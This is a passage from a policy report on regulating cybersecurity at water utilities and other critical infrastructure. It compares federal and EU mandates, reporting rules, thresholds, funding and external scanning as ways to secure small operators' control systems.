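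Better monitoring at regulated sites can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose regulated sites notice all 20 of their break-ins, while unregulated sites have 30 and notice 20. The survey would show equal incident rates even though regulated sites had a third fewer break-ins. Equal reported rates are therefore weak evidence that rules fail to keep intruders out.

A rule could be worthwhile even if the true reduction is less than half. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, an operator that chose its own best budget still had a 6.3% yearly chance of a break-in costing everyone affected a total of $5 million, an expected loss of $315,000 a year. A rule that cut this by a quarter would save about $79,000 a year, slightly more than the $75,000 a year that TSA's paperwork costs each pipeline company. The firewalls would cost extra, and the $5 million is an invented figure, so this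 only illustrates how large an effect a regulator would need to justify a rule.

A better study would compare operators just above and just below a legal threshold. Under New York's proposed rules, a water system serving 3,600 people would need a cybersecurity programme and one serving 3,000 would not. Systems of these sizes are otherwise similar, so if the larger ones began to suffer less damage than the smaller ones after the rules took effect, the rules would be the most likely cause. Researchers would need many attacks on systems near the threshold to detect a difference.

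### What federal agencies do when CISA orders them

CISA's directives to civilian federal agencies allow another comparison, between organisations that have to obey and organisations that don't. *BOD 22-01*, from 2021, created CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws and requires the agencies to fix each one by a set date. Other organisations don't have to meet those dates.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) found that agencies bound by the directive were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a catalogued flaw by its deadline. The report was written for Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning them from outside. On average, organisations met 40% of the deadlines. If that were the rate for organisations not bound by the directive, the agencies would have met about 65%.

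Federal agencies differ from a typical company in other ways, including their size and their access to CISA's help. Bitsight's scans also detected only about a fifth of the catalogue, the part visible from the internet. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) also found faster repairs in regulated sectors such as health care and telecommunications, but it only presumes that regulation is the reason. Still, the two results agree, and a binding order with a deadline is the most likely reason for at least part of the gap Bitsight found.

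Another federal order has gone worse. In December 2024 CISA gave agencies until June 2025 to adopt a set of secure settings for cloud software, including MFA. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 14 of 102 agencies met the deadline and that the number complying had risen to 24 by February 2026. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. The test was strict, because an agency failed if it missed one mandatory setting.

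The other order, from the White House budget office, required agencies to inventory their networked devices, including OT, by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that two years after the deadline, 15 of 22 large agencies had an inventory, 11 were keeping it up to date and seven met every requirement. Agencies cited technical limits, a lack of resources and competing priorities. The budget office had also not issued guidance for 2026, so agencies had no current deadline.

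These agencies have security staff and budgets that a small town lacks, yet they left basic controls unfinished when nobody could penalise them. This is evidence against the idea that either a legal duty alone or grants alone would close the gap.

### British reviews and insurance claims

The British government has reviewed its 2018 network security regulations twice, in 2020 and 2022. The second review found that more than half of the operators covered had updated or strengthened their security policies since the regulations began. The government took this as a sign that the regulations were working but that progress was too slow. However, a stronger policy does not necessarily mean that an operator has put defences in place, and neither review could show how many attacks had failed because of the regulations.

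Insurers can measure harm more directly because they see companies' claims. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. MFA made a difference only when a company used it for all remote logins, all administrator accounts and all sensitive data. Those companies were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, the equivalent of a 7% chance instead of 10%. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by turning off unneeded services, were nearly six times less likely to suffer one.

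The clients filled in the questionnaires themselves, and a company that hardens its computers probably does other things well too. The data also mostly concern office systems. The MFA result still matters for how rules are written, because a company that protects its staff's logins but not the integrator's may get little benefit. NIS2's "where appropriate" could therefore weaken security more than it seems to.

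### The tools side by side

The mandates and voluntary programmes described so far compare as follows. "Decision to force" means the time from the decision to act until operators had to comply.

| Tool | Who it covers | Legal basis | Decision to force | How specific | Who checks | Penalty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's goals | Any operator | None | Never binding | Named practices | Nobody | None | Operator |
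| NERC CIP | About 1,670 grid organisations | 2005 statute | 68 months for network monitoring | Detailed measures | Regional auditors | Up to about $1.58m per violation per day | Mostly electricity customers |
| TSA pipeline directives | About 100 companies | 2001 emergency power | Under 3 weeks for the first order | Results, with an approved plan | TSA inspectors | Civil fines | Company |
| 2018 water law | About 9,400 drinking water systems | Statute | Up to 32 months | An assessment and a plan | Mostly the utility itself | Fines, rarely used | Utility |
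| EPA's 2023 memorandum | Nearly 144,000 water systems | New reading of old rules | At once, withdrawn after 7 months | General check of OT | State inspectors | Existing drinking water enforcement | Utility and state |
| NIS2 | Larger companies in 18 sectors | EU directive and national laws | 22 months planned, nearly 4 years so far in some countries | Broad measures | National authorities, often after an incident | Maximum of at least €7m or 1.4% of turnover | Company |
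| CMMC | About 200,000 defence suppliers | Contract terms | Nearly 6 years, then partly suspended | 110 requirements at Level 2 | The company itself, for now | Lost contracts, triple damages for false claims | Contractor |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products sold in the EU | EU regulation | 38 months | Results | The maker or an outside assessor | Up to €15m or 2.5% of turnover | Maker, then buyers |

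The two American programmes with regular outside inspections, NERC CIP and TSA's, cover fewer than 2,000 organisations between them. The EPA memorandum and CMMC were each meant to bring outside checks to more than 100,000 organisations, but the memorandum lost its checks after a lawsuit and CMMC lost its because there were too few assessors. A regulator that wants to reach small operators needs a cheaper way of checking them.

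### Named measures, results and lists that change

Prescriptive rules can go out of date, as NERC's password rule did, and performance-based rules need more skill from companies and regulators. For the most basic measures, though, the choice between them hardly matters. A rule that no PLC may accept connections from the public internet specifies a result, and the operator can achieve it by using a private cellular network, installing a gateway or disconnecting the PLC. The rule is also as definite as any prescriptive one and means the same thing in every plant. Monitoring is different because what counts as abnormal traffic depends on the plant, so a plan agreed with the regulator makes more sense.

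A third way to write a rule is to keep the directive the same and update a list, as CISA does with its catalogue of exploited flaws. CISA adds flaws as attackers start to use them, about 17 a month in 2023 according to Edwards. Most came with a three-week deadline. CISA has since replaced the fixed deadlines through a newer directive, so it could also correct the main part of the rule without starting again.

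Something similar could work for utilities. A law could require them to act within a set time on a short list of dangerous configurations that CISA maintains. Under such a law, CISA could have added directly connected cellular modems to the list in a day in July 2026. CISA only catalogues flaws that have a fix, and many flaws in water equipment have none, so the law would have to cover isolating devices as well as patching them. Congress would also have to limit what CISA could add, since utilities would have no chance to comment on each entry.

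*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) points out a weakness in rules that require only a process. Under NIS2, and from late 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company must have a procedure for handling flaws and follow it, but neither law requires it to fix a particular flaw before a particular release. A company could record and rate a serious flaw, postpone the repair and still have followed its procedure.

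### Size thresholds and shared contractors

Thresholds save inspectors' time and, in the water sector, exclude few customers. But every threshold in the table applies to each operator separately. An integrator that maintains water systems for 60 towns of 3,000 people each has access to the water supply of 180,000 people, more than twice Plymouth's population, yet none of those towns would reach a threshold of 3,300.

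A regulator could instead count the people who depend on one remote-access platform and assign the platform to the tier for that total. The integrator would then need MFA, separate accounts for each customer and someone to monitor the connections. It has more staff for this than any of the towns, and it would do the work once instead of 60 times. If the work cost $100,000 a year and the 60 towns had 72,000 households between them, passing the cost on in the integrator's fees would add a few dollars per household a year at most.

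The towns would still need a minimum duty of their own, because a town can also buy a modem without asking the integrator. A ban on exposed PLCs and default passwords would have prevented most of what happened in July, and a town could comply without hiring permanent staff.

### Checking from the outside

Regulators could check a ban on internet-exposed PLCs without visiting sites. Bitsight studied more than a million organisations this way and found that 35% had at least one known exploited flaw visible from the internet during 2023. Forescout found 4,407 exposed Rockwell controllers in August 2026. Tracing their owners would take about two person-years at one hour per controller, or about 21 at ten hours. Inspecting every American water provider the way TSA inspects pipelines would take about 3,500 person-years.

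The hard part is tracing the owner of a cellular modem, but the carrier knows which customer pays for the SIM card. Requiring carriers to pass on warnings from CISA would solve much of this problem without giving the government a list of every utility's addresses. Utilities would also learn about modems they had forgotten, as long as someone still reads the bills.

Scanning becomes less reliable once operators have a stake in the result. Sistany makes this point about software companies, which can raise the share of known flaws they have fixed by looking for fewer flaws. A utility could likewise get a clean report by registering only three of its ten addresses. Sistany proposes publishing the scan's coverage alongside the score. A regulator could also get utilities' addresses from carriers' records instead of relying on the ones utilities choose to give.

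Scans also can't check segmentation, and they can't easily tell whether a gateway uses MFA unless someone tries to log in, so large utilities would still need inspections. For a small town, a clean scan and a photograph of the modem cabinet would be modest evidence, but more than any regulator has now.

### Who pays for a mandate

A mandate helps private utilities to recover their costs, but towns have to raise the money from their own customers. Securing two wells costs about $5,000, so even if all 49,500 of the country's community water systems needed the same repair, it would cost roughly $250 million. Schiff's bill would authorise more than that for drinking water in a single year.

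The timing of payment matters as well as the amount. If grants come before the duty, they help only the towns that apply. If the duty comes first, a council with no money may break the law through no fault of its own. One answer is to set the duty and reimburse a fixed amount once an outside scan shows that the device has gone offline. The scan would be proof of the work, so the town would not need a consultant to write an application. A reimbursement of $2,500 a site would cover most of the work in the two-well example.

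This arrangement would work better for replacing modems than for monitoring, which costs money every month and which a scan cannot confirm. It would also reward towns that had neglected the problem. A regulator could reduce this unfairness at little extra cost by also paying towns that had replaced their modems within the past few years.

### One incident, several reports

Regulated companies complain most about duplication. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies, 48 of which require incident reports. The rules cluster in a few sectors. Transport has 22, of which 11 require incident reports, financial services have 19, of which 15 do, and energy has 19, of which two do.

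GAO's nine sectors do not include water, or manufacturing apart from defence suppliers. Some companies therefore report the same break-in several times while others need not report it to anyone. GAO calls the overlaps "potentially" duplicative because it matched rules by the type of report they require and did not check whether any company had to file the same thing twice. The Congressional Research Service notes that nobody has a clear account of the problem's scope.

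According to Ampyx Cyber, finance representatives on GAO's July 2026 panel described a credit union that must report an incident to its regulator within 72 hours. If it is also a public company or falls under CISA's planned rule, it faces further deadlines ranging from 24 hours to four business days, each with its own definition of an incident. In Geller (2026), *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, representatives of three sectors say conflicting requirements like these make their jobs much harder.

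Congress tried to create a common rule with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of March 2022. Once CISA finishes the regulation, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. It then postponed public meetings during a government shutdown and sent the final text to the White House on 1 October 2026. The text was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

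Whether CIRCIA replaces other reports or adds one more depends on details that the White House has not released. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into aligning the rule with existing requirements. Combining reports is possible, since electricity companies may already use one form to meet both the Energy Department's and NERC's reporting requirements. Other efforts have stalled. A forum of regulators that discussed overlapping requirements has not met since late 2024, and by May 2026 the Department of Homeland Security had not reported any progress on the eight recommendations it made in 2023.

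A single report saves companies time, but it protects other operators only if it arrives soon enough to warn them. The attacks on Minnesota's water systems took place on 26 and 27 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 29 or 30 July, and the FBI and CISA issued their warnings on 30 July anyway. The 2024 proposal also covered only water systems serving more than 3,300 people, which would have exempted Braham. When an attack spreads within a day, phoning the state helps other operators more than filing a form.

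CIRCIA's more lasting benefit could be the evidence it produces, because the law requires victims to describe the defences they had in place. After a few years, CISA could report how many victims had MFA on the account the intruder used. By also surveying operators that were not attacked, it could estimate how much each control helps. Industry representatives whom GAO convened in September 2025 asked for measures of whether regulations work, and these estimates would be one.

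Incident reports will provide poor evidence if the reporting threshold is wrong. In the first four years of NERC's current reporting standard, companies filed 16 reports, and none met the definition of a reportable incident. The evidence will also be poor if companies are afraid to share information, and a 2015 law that protects them from lawsuits when they exchange threat information was due to expire in December 2026 (Geller, 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

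### Whether compliance improves security

Security staff often say that compliance is not security, and Sistany describes a good example from product certification. Under the Common Criteria scheme, evaluators may certify a product with known, unfixed flaws if exploiting them would take more time and expertise than an attacker is likely to have. AI reduces the time and expertise needed, but evaluators revisit a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, not when attacks become easier, so a certificate can stay valid after the reasoning behind it no longer holds.

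Compliance work can also take staff time away from repairs, which are already falling behind. Verizon's 2026 report, which Sistany cites, found that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The security company Qualys found that the number of these flaws to deal with, counted once for each affected machine, had grown by 78% to 527 million. Multiplying the shares by the totals suggests that staff fixed about 22% more than in the previous year, but the number to fix grew faster.

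A company that complies by producing a document can still be insecure, as were the defence contractors that had promised MFA and not installed it. Compliance is much closer to security when it requires passing a test. For example, a PLC that doesn't respond to a scan from the internet is safe from the method that attackers used in July, whatever its owner wrote in a policy.

Most of the operators that lost control of their pumps in July had neither a competent team nor a better plan that a rule could displace. A short list of tested requirements would improve their security even if it left out a great deal. Critics of mandates usually have large companies in mind, where a rule might distract a competent team from more urgent work.

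### Rules that take years and attackers who need months

Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to match the best closed models on cyber tasks. Few of the measures described here work that quickly.

| Measure | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Plymouth's crews disconnect their PLCs | Within a day |
| FBI and CISA warn operators after the July attacks | 3 to 4 days |
| TSA issues its first pipeline directive after Colonial | Under 3 weeks |
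| Usual deadline for federal agencies to fix an exploited flaw | 3 weeks |
| Alpena approves new modems | 9 weeks |
| Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements | 38 months |
| NERC's standard for monitoring inside control centres | 68 months |

The fast measures were urgent and simple, and in each case somebody already had the authority to act. TSA's later requirements took far longer, because companies had to write plans and TSA had to approve them. CISA's directives also move quickly, although agencies don't always follow them. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reports that a coalition is now asking CISA for a directive on the government's own OT. It would not bind utilities, but federal buildings and laboratories use many of the same controllers, and integrators that learned to secure them could do the same for other customers.

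Contracts are the other quick way to require basic defences. An insurer can ask for proof of MFA at the next yearly renewal, and a state can attach a condition to a grant. These requirements can also be removed quickly, as when the Pentagon removed CMMC's outside assessments in a day.

How quickly operators must act also depends on whether a measure has to be repeated. Patches have to be installed repeatedly, and AI finds flaws faster while plants can't install fixes much faster than before. Sistany argues that writing the patch is seldom the slow step, since organisations also have to test it, schedule it and deal with whatever it breaks. In a plant, that means waiting for an outage. Once a PLC is off the public internet, however, a flaw discovered next year is no easier to reach from outside. Closing an unneeded account, such as the one at Colonial, also gives lasting protection. Rules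 that take years should therefore favour measures that stay useful as attackers improve, such as separation and one-way gateways, over measures tied to today's attacks.

The water sector has no equivalent of TSA's power to issue emergency orders in the months before such rules take effect. Congress could create one with the same safeguards and limit the orders to steps an operator can complete in a few weeks with existing staff, such as disconnecting a device, changing a password or switching to manual control. TSA's first detailed emergency rules went badly because they required much more than that.
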